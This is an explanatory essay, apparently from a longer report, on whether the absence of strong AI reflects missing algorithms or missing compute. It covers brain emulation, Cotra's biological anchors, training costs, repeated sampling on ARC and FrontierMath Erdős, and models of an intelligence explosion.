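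Nobody has fully simulated a worm, although many people have tried. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. In its 2018 version, signals went from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm could not respond to what it touched or smelled. BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback and could zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, and its developers adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. A real worm also learns to avoid smells it associates with harm, sleeps, and searches for food in several different ways, and no simulation yet does all this.

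Much of the missing information is about how the neurons behave. Biologists have measured only some of the worm's ion channels directly, so OpenWorm borrowed values from other species. The wiring map shows where neurons connect, but not fully how strongly they affect each other. Randi and colleagues measured these effects in 2023 by activating individual neurons in living worms and recording the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues report that none of the simulations includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

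Results from fruit flies are more encouraging. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 emulation report, and his colleagues built a model from a map of about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in a fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same simple rule and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. So a model based on a good wiring map can predict a lot, at least about simple behaviour. One reason this works less well for the worm may be that many of its neurons send gradually varying signals instead of the sharp pulses that simple models assume.

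The worm is a good example of missing data. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing the details of a brain from understanding how they produce intelligence, and argue that an emulation mainly needs the details. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares scanning a brain to reading a neural network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Someone who copied those numbers correctly and knew the rule for using them could run the network without knowing how to train one or why it works.

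In the case of the worm, the argument from large clusters therefore correctly concludes that "something other than speed" is missing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the missing thing must be an algorithm for intelligence. One could call the rule by which a neuron responds to its inputs an algorithm, but biologists would find it by measuring neurons. A theory of how minds create knowledge, such as the one Deutsch wants, would not tell them how strong a particular synapse is.

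So the failure to emulate brains is poor evidence about AI designed from scratch. The developers of language models did not copy any brain's wiring, and they don't need a finished emulation of the worm. Emulation would produce a working mind without anyone having to discover how to design one, but emulating a human brain is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and mapping it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Imaging a whole brain this way within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would still not show how each neuron behaves.

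## Running a mind and training one

The most serious objection to the argument from large clusters is that a machine that could run a finished mind slowly may be far too small to train one. An emulated brain would start with a lifetime's learning, but a mind designed from scratch has to acquire that learning, and the cluster has to do all the computing this takes.

### The cost of an education

Suppose a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and takes thirty years to reach its best work. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so its education takes

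10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

A machine with exactly the right speed for one mind would need thirty years to do this. Slower machines soon become hopeless.

| Slowdown factor | Three-hour exam | Thirty-year education |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 hours | 300 years |
| 100 | 12.5 days | 3,000 years |
| 1,000 | 125 days | 30,000 years |

An examiner could wait 125 days for a result, but the candidate would have had to start school during the last ice age.

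The largest supercomputers of 1998 did about 3 × 10^12 operations a second. Even at Moravec's lower figure for a mind, 10^14 operations a second, they would have needed about a thousand years to complete one education. The absence of strong AI in 1998 therefore shows that nobody had a finished mind to run, but it is almost no evidence of whether anybody knew how to train one.

Development also takes more than one attempt, as jacob_cannell told Lumifer in 2015. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, is more optimistic in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He expects one or two full-length training runs to be enough, along with many smaller studies. He believes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after working out the settings on smaller models. But the smaller studies need compute too. If final runs use only a tenth of a laboratory's research and development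 compute, as one estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, the whole project needs ten times as much compute as the final training.

Clusters are now so large that these totals no longer look impossible. The 200,000 H100 chips in the previous section perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so at full speed they would perform 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes, though this helps only if all the chips can work together to train a single mind.

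### When many processors can share the learning

Developers divide the work of training a neural network by giving each group of chips its own copy of the network and a different portion of the text. Each copy computes an adjustment to its numbers. The system then applies the average adjustment to every copy, so every copy learns from all the portions. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly in batches of about 3.2 million. Its training therefore took roughly 100,000 steps, each of which started from the numbers that the previous step had produced. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but in 2018 researchers at OpenAI found that beyond a certain size, which differs from task to task, extra examples in a batch add little.

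A person can't learn faster by making copies of herself, having each study something different, and merging what they learned. If a brain-like program had the same limitation, a cluster could speed up its training only by running a single mind faster than real time. Byrnes considers how fast that could be, using DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II* and took 14 days to train with about 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate of computation, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the mind would experience about 80 seconds for every second of real time.

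Traffic between chips might prevent this. AI Impacts' figures for data movement suggested that supercomputers in 2015 couldn't quite keep up with one brain in real time. But much of a brain's traffic would stay within individual chips, and Byrnes estimates traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the headline figure, though he says he is no expert on parallel computing.

More chips don't speed up training when a program has to wait for events in the outside world. A program that learns to farm can tend a thousand fields at once, but it has to wait for the harvest, and if each season's lesson builds on the last, thirty lessons take thirty years. The same would be true of a robot that needed tens of thousands of hours of handling objects, one after another. Byrnes thinks such slow real-world training is very unlikely to be necessary, because programmers can feed a program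 books, videos and simulated worlds as fast as it can take them in. The success of language models supports his view about written knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about skills that people learn mainly by acting and seeing the results months later.

### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defined TAI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The weights here come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

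| Anchor | What sets the cost | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that does ten times as much computing as a brain | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| Genome | As above, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

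She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that even the evolution figure was too low.

The three neural-network versions differ in how much experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra multiplies the computing for each second of experience by the length of one example and by the number of examples. Her median for short tasks, 10^31, corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 examples of 32 seconds each:

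10^16 × 32 × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^31.

If each example lasted a year, the cost would be about a million times higher. She called this length her biggest source of uncertainty.

For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm, or about 10^4 operations a second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

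The 200,000-chip cluster would need about 16 trillion years for this, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. If strong AI required that much computation, we could not infer anything about algorithms from its absence.

The lifetime anchor starts from the same 10^24 FLOP as the education above. Cotra first multiplied this by a thousand, partly because models already needed far more data than a person sees, and partly because people usually make things much less efficiently than nature does. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a program would have to acquire.

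She then raised the median again, to 10^28 FLOP, using a version of the argument from large clusters. AlphaStar's training had cost about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if ten or a hundred times as much compute could produce transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it. None had, so she ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10^27.

Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that brains learn by a method very different from today's neural networks and that nobody knows what it is. In that case no company could have used it, however much it spent. He also objects to the thousandfold increase, because Carlsmith's 10^15 already includes the extra computation needed to imitate a brain on computer chips, and a further penalty for human clumsiness counts that computation twice. Once engineers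 understood the method, they could program it directly without imitating neurons, and training should then take less than 10^24 FLOP. He thinks such a training run could plausibly cost under $10 million.

So the absence of strong AI doesn't show which of them is right. Cotra takes the method as given and concludes that training must require more computing power. Byrnes concludes instead that the right method must be missing, because he takes the computing requirement as given.

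### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and later forecasters. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that strong AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People know enough about food and electricity to see that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They know much less about how a brain or a future AI uses computing, and Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance is no reason to expect them to use the same amount. He makes the same objection to estimates based on the amount of computing evolution used.

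One difference he describes is speed. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at the speed of perception can take at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this with a huge number of neurons working at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and many slow processors can't always replace one fast one. Some jobs that take a brain an enormous amount of computing may therefore take very little on a chip.

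Yudkowsky also argues that strong AI needs less computing power as people learn more about how to build it. Nobody can chart how either the knowledge or the computing requirement changes. If he is right, a comparison with the brain can't establish that today's clusters are large enough for present methods, which weakens the argument from large clusters. But he is confident that, with enough knowledge, people could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a human brain puts to good use. His conclusion that knowledge is missing doesn't depend on observing an idle cluster.

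According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, he grants that Moravec ignored training, and he thinks the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Cotra's figures for the two are 17 powers of ten apart, so this concession does very little to narrow the estimate of how much computing power training needs.

Later events favoured Cotra and Yudkowsky on different points. Cotra's report gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that she had been roughly right about spending and chip prices but had expected algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Later data suggested that their efficiency tripled each year. Better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed much faster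 than she expected, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But the improvement was steady, and Alexander saw no sign of the radically new method that he took Yudkowsky to expect.

### Wasteful learning or an unpaid bill

Developers have now used far more compute than the basic lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. Published estimates by outsiders are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), or 20 and 500 times that figure. The companies don't publish the totals. The comparison also depends on how fast the brain computes. If a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4 used only a fifth of that. Grok 4 would still have used five times as much as a person, yet it fell short of matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

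If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is ten times Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of her lowest neural-network median. The conversion is generous because some of the measured efficiency gains depend on the size of the run.

One explanation is that present methods learn wastefully and a better learning algorithm is missing. The best evidence is the amount of text they need. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of thirteen. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. That is very roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times as many as the child hears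 in those thirteen years. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and at the same pace Qwen3's would take about 12,000.

The gap makes training look more wasteful than it is, because children also learn from seeing, touching and being corrected, and models learn things no thirteen-year-old knows, such as tax law and how to write in a hundred languages. The best BabyLM models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical English about as well as some much larger models. But nobody has trained a model to a teenager's general competence on so little text.

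Training on far more text than a person takes in also doesn't have to mean using more compute than a brain. GPT-3 read 100 lifetimes' worth of text but used less than a third of the compute in the lifetime figure. A network of its size reading three tokens a second does only about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Carlsmith allows for a brain. Its developers trained a network much smaller than a brain on much more text.

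The other explanation is that the comparison with a child leaves out most of what it took to produce the child's mind. A network starts training with random numbers, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, training a model has to cover some of what evolution did as well as what a child learns.

The genome limits how much ready-made knowledge evolution can have passed on. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, and a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so there is at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. That is far too little to specify what an adult knows, but the genome could hold compact instructions for building a good learner, along with some helpful expectations. Those instructions would be an algorithm that evolution's computing produced and people haven't worked out, so the two explanations are closer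 than they look.

They differ over how much computing it would take to find the instructions. Someone who understood them could write them down with hardly any computing, while someone who didn't would have to search for them. Training is such a search. As Carlsmith points out in his report for Open Philanthropy, it turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write.

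Evolution was a very inefficient search, so 10^41 FLOP is probably far more than training a strong AI requires. Cotra notes that AlphaStar's training used less computation than all the animals alive did in one second. If developers needed as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been no more intelligent than an early jellyfish.

She also looked for evidence that the genome's small size might let a program be trained cheaply. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, but its brain is far smaller. If genome size determined the cost, training a mouse-sized program to pick up new games quickly should have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Nobody had produced one despite various attempts, and she counted this as substantial evidence against the idea. It is evidence only against a cheap search with known methods because, as she says, nobody knew how to design a program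 that develops from as few numbers as a genome contains.

A method that took an untrained network to a teenager's competence on 100 million words would show that present training is wasteful. If training mostly repeats evolution's work, the heavy computation should be needed only once, and a trained model should then learn each new subject about as efficiently as a person does. Language models partly fit this, since they can learn a task from a few examples in their instructions. But Sutskever complains that they generalise much worse than people, which suggests that training hasn't yet reproduced everything evolution achieved.

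### Could a supercomputer of 2012 have trained GPT-3?

The argument from large clusters can be checked against a case where the answer is now known. In November 2012 Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the world's fastest supercomputer, with a measured speed of 1.76 × 10^16 FLOP/s. GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. At full speed Titan would have needed

(3.14 × 10^23) ÷ (1.76 × 10^16) ≈ 1.8 × 10^7 seconds,

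or about 207 days. Training runs rarely keep processors fully busy, and at 30 per cent of that speed the run would have taken nearly two years.

The two-year estimate is easier to meet than Titan's official speed suggests, because that speed is for 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than a neural network needs. With 32-bit numbers, Titan's 18,688 graphics chips could do about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at their peak, so two years would be enough even if the chips spent more than nine-tenths of their time waiting. Titan couldn't have gained much from the 16-bit numbers that OpenAI used, because its chips had no fast circuits for them.

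Titan had enough memory to train GPT-3, though using it would have been awkward. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and training in 32-bit format takes about 16 bytes for each, to hold the number, its latest adjustment and two running averages. That makes 2.8 terabytes, and Titan's graphics chips had 112 terabytes in total. But each chip had only 6 gigabytes, so a single copy of the network would have filled more than 460 of them. Engineers did not write the software for splitting up networks of this size until several years later.

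There was probably enough text as well. Common Crawl had collected about 3.8 billion web pages in 2012. Researchers at Google later extracted more than 150 billion tokens of clean English from a smaller crawl, and training a network on the same text two or three times works nearly as well as using new text. Google had also scanned books containing about 360 billion English words, though copyright would have been a problem.

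So Titan was big enough, and anyone making the argument from large clusters in 2012 would have been right to conclude that something other than speed was missing. Nobody had the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, or several of the techniques that make very deep networks trainable. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, an LSTM would have wasted more than 99 per cent of the computation in a run that large. A lack of computing power didn't prevent the transformer's discovery either, since Titan could have done the transformer paper's published experiments, about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, in around two hours at 30 per cent of its measured speed.

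But nobody had a reason to use Titan for language either. The machine cost about $97 million and ran for seven years, so a two-year run would have taken up roughly $28 million of that, before electricity, and Titan could have completed only three such runs. Scientists competed for time on it to study climate, materials and nuclear reactors. That same autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest after training on two gaming graphics cards. Nobody yet had a scaling law to predict that thousands of chips would do much better.

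We can't tell from Titan alone whether people would have used it if they had known the algorithm. Summit, its successor, is a better test. It opened at Oak Ridge in June 2018 with 27,648 newer chips and a combined peak of about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 per cent of that peak it could have trained GPT-3 in about four days, and at 10 per cent in less than two weeks. OpenAI published GPT-2, whose design is almost the same as GPT-3's, in February 2019, and GPT-3 in May 2020.

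For fifteen months, the design was public and a large enough machine was running, but GPT-3 had not appeared. Anyone who applied the argument from large clusters to GPT-3's abilities in 2019 would have wrongly concluded that an algorithm was missing. People had the algorithm but lacked confidence that a training run a hundred times larger would be worth the money. Companies now pay for much larger runs of methods they trust, so a similar delay is less likely for a well-known design, though still quite possible for an idea that has been tested only at small scale, with mediocre results.

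## Whether more time can make up for less ability

Nobody got GPT-3's abilities out of GPT-2 by running the smaller model for longer. A slow machine only delays a given program, but a weaker program may or may not catch up with a stronger one when given more time. This matters because a company with a cluster but no strong AI can still give its existing system an enormous amount of time.

### Faster minds and better ones

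In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked a mailing list whether a human brain, or even a dog's, would become a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) if it were sped up enough. Yudkowsky (1997) replied that it would if intelligence is defined in exaflops (units of 10^18 operations a second), but not if intelligence means smartness.

Drawing on Turing, Bostrom argued that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any program by hand, including that of a superintelligence. He thought dogs could do it too. In his example, trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, and each push is one basic step of a computation. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains onto a gigantic computer. When a bored dog makes a mistake, the others outvote it and it receives an electric shock. The dogs as a group can then perform feats of genius.

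The recipe also calls for a "universal intelligence algorithm", which supplies all the genius, while the poodles just follow its instructions quickly. Without that program, a poodle running a million times faster would be no more intelligent. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar objection to the idea that anything able to compute can eventually understand everything. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and somebody would have to teach the ant to use them. So Turing's result can't turn a weak mind into a strong one unless somebody already has the strong mind's program, and according to the argument from large clusters, nobody does.

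Bostrom (1998) later named the two possibilities weak superintelligence, a human-like brain running faster, and strong superintelligence, one that is also better in kind. A transhumanist *FAQ* with nearly the same wording adds that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a person's, though it says the distinction may not be clear-cut. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the two speed and quality superintelligence. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the second as at least as fast as a typical human mind and much more intelligent. The machine in the argument from large clusters would think as well as a person but far more slowly, so neither term fits it.

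The book also describes collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought that each form is best at different tasks but that any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind might use its extra time to design a better one. This makes the distinction between speed and quality less sharp, at least for a mind already good enough to do that.

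The guide also compares one fast mind with many ordinary ones. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would finish only a little sooner than one. Many tasks don't divide up at all. Bostrom points out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A cluster running many copies of a model has the same limitation, because the copies can try many things at once but none of them thinks faster.

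The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) went further, arguing that intelligence might lie in finding the right item in a large memory, and that it is hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. That is too strong for programs that search, such as chess programs, which benefit from extra time. Language model developers have found several ways to get a similar benefit.

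### How a finished model uses extra time

One way to use extra time is to have a language model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next. With more steps, it can consider more cases, check a calculation or abandon a bad approach. But if it doesn't notice a mistake, it will build on it, and further steps will take it further from the right answer.

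Another way is to ask again. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer next time. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

To reach a 95 per cent chance, the number of tries has to be about 3 divided by p.

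| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 95 per cent chance | Time at one hour a try, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 29 hours |
| 1 per cent | about 300 | 12.5 days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 340 years |
| Zero | no number is enough | never |

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a patient owner could rely on it by running it many times, though it would look useless to someone who tried it once. If the chance is one in a million, the owner needs a large cluster to make enough attempts, and if it is zero, even a large cluster doesn't help. Someone who has seen only ten failures can't tell which of these cases applies.

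Real attempts at a problem are rarely independent. Algorithms that rely on random numbers are an exception, and Gwern notes that programmers rerun them until an error is less likely than a hardware fault. A standard test for prime numbers misses a non-prime at most one time in four, so after 20 runs the chance of a mistake is below one in a trillion. This works because every run uses fresh random numbers, but a language model's attempts all come from the same training. If the model lacks an idea on its first attempt, it will probably still lack it after many more.

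The chance of success also varies a lot between problems, so the average can mislead. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six in each run and eight altogether, so it solved four both times. If it had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, two runs would have solved about eleven different problems, and probably at most one twice. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different software around the model, but it suggests that the model could solve a few problems fairly reliably and had little chance with most of the others.

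The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is right, but someone still has to identify it. If p is 1 per cent, 300 tries produce about three right answers and 297 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer, as Bostrom's poodles did, works if the wrong answers are all different, but fails if forty of them agree.

A checker solves this problem if it is accurate enough. It might be software that verifies each step of a proof, or a set of tests for a computer program. The system can then search, discarding what fails and building on what passes, without finishing every hopeless attempt. But if only one answer in a million is right and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, it will accept about a thousand wrong answers for every right one.

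### What larger budgets have bought

An early public test came in December 2024, when OpenAI let ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, try a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent with 6 samples per puzzle, within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took 172 times as much computing. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

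Willison (2024), a software developer, cited results for a separate set of 400 public puzzles. On these, o3 scored 82.8 per cent for $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle, and 91.5 per cent with roughly 172 times the computing. If the price had grown in proportion, the second run would have cost over $1.1 million. On both sets, the extra computing roughly halved the number of failures. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, interpreted o3 as searching through possible chains of reasoning, guided by the underlying language model. Heidenstedt quotes him as saying that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

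A weaker model had already gained much more from repeated tries. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs, a partial check on whether a program was right. He reached 50 per cent on public puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved fewer than one in ten. Some of the gain came from careful instructions and a round of corrections. Extra computing still made up for a lot of missing ability, though o3 did much better with 6 samples than GPT-4o did with 8,000 programs.

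Puzzles with known answers are easier to search than problems nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and separate software checked the result. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

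A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The testers didn't yet know Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice what they had assumed, so the budget was looser than planned. Its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra solved a third problem for $405, but the testers did not count that solution.

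This third problem was Erdős's problem 1, from 1931, about sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every selection adds up to a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

The testers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. Astra solved five problems in total.

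| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repetition clearly helped with the last two problems, which a single attempt would probably have missed. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. If those attempts were independent, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 2 per cent. The results are consistent with a chance of 1 per cent or of one in a million. At $300 an attempt, a 95 per cent chance of solving one of these problems would cost about $90,000 in the first case, which a rich university could afford, and about $900 million in the second.

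The test also leaves open whether a weaker model could have matched Astra by trying more often. The four other models each tried problems 74 and 126 once and failed both, while Astra solved them every time. If the other models had a 50 per cent chance on each problem, the probability of all eight attempts failing would be 1 in 256, so they are almost certainly less able than Astra. But if their chance was 5 per cent, eight failures would be the likely result, and about 60 tries at $300 each, or $18,000 in total, would probably solve problem 74. Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts only with Astra, so the test doesn't show how much one would have to spend on the older models to match it.

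Companies' own announcements are less useful for this purpose. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that these usually leave out the problems a system tried and failed to solve. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems and said the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost in their test at about $10,000, because they counted the failures and required a proof in Lean.

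Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra had failed at least twice on at least five of the newly solved problems. It may have had a small chance of solving those, or it may have lacked the necessary abilities. Epoch AI lists the solutions without budgets, so they don't show whether a better model or more spending made the difference.

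### A crowd of students and one exceptional researcher

Settling a conjecture is a single task with a clear test of success, but research combines many tasks, and some have no such test. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), who works at the research institute GovAI, criticises the standard economic model of research for adding everyone's work into one total. In that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

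History offers only ambiguous evidence about how much adding researchers helps. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, which would also explain the decline.

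Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing. The tasks depend on one another, so extra output on one only partly compensates for too little on another. If there are L human researchers and AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research output can't exceed

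L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With his value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing, because people still have to do the other half. At 90 per cent of the tasks the ceiling is about 370 times.

Greater capability can't make up for low efficiency either. Suppose the chips available to a company can do only as much work as its human staff. Even an AI able to do almost every task would then at most double the company's total output, because the same computing power would have to be spread over more tasks.

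He uses the model to study a software intelligence explosion, the self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware that Cunningham and colleagues also considered, and he keeps the number of human researchers fixed as well. Because new ideas get harder to find, the acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles both AI's efficiency and the ceiling in the formula above. From recent trends, he estimates that each doubling of research yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 of the ceiling, but both estimates have very wide ranges that include values too low to meet the conditions.

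In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, the efficiency condition held in 56 per cent, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli says that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to give one. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

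"Compute" in his model means only inference compute, which runs the automated researchers. He leaves out training and experiment compute, although he calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His result therefore can't settle whether laboratories with plenty of AI researchers would end up waiting for experiments.

The finding that neither quantity replaces the other also comes largely from Tadepalli's assumptions. He assumes that AI either can or can't do a task, which leaves out AI that succeeds once in a hundred tries. Within a task, he treats better work and more work as interchangeable, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction equal one brilliant choice. He acknowledges this second assumption and thinks it is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

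The distinction is still useful for the argument from large clusters. A slow machine reduces how much work an AI does in a day, and waiting makes up for that, but it doesn't increase the share of tasks the AI can do. Strong AI must be able to do nearly all tasks. A shortage of computing could still be why that share is too small. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software caused only 46 per cent of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and that more computing caused the rest.

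### Where slow running helps

Slow running works best on a problem that stays the same, such as an open conjecture. The proof can take a year, a wrong attempt wastes only computing time, and Lean rejects it without a mathematician having to read it. But Lean also makes the work harder. OpenAI's proof about one Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. Slow running also suits writing programs when good tests exist and designing components that engineers can simulate accurately.

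Extra computing helps much less when answers have to be checked in the physical world. Sandberg (2018) points out that faster computers run into limits on communication and the slow response of physical machinery. A system could propose 300 drugs in an afternoon, but if each has a 1 per cent chance of working, somebody has to run about 300 trials to be fairly sure of finding one that does. The computer's speed would hardly affect how long that takes.

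More time helps least with work that has no dependable check, such as choosing a research question, judging a political risk or deciding what a novel should be about. A weak system could produce a million research questions overnight, but someone with good judgement would have to read them to find the good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it harder to work out what to prove than to prove it.

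## What today's largest clusters already run

Moravec and his critics in 1998, and Lumifer in 2015, could assume that nobody was running a strong AI. By the end of 2026, some of the best-known people in the AI industry were saying that strong AI was already running.

### Mathematics problems with one right answer

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems, each about the size of a small research project. Epoch AI keeps the problems private, and each has one definite answer that software can check. When the set came out in July 2025, the best AI systems scored about 5 per cent. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that opened the same day, gives 6.25 per cent, or three problems out of 48. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6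 per cent in September 2026.

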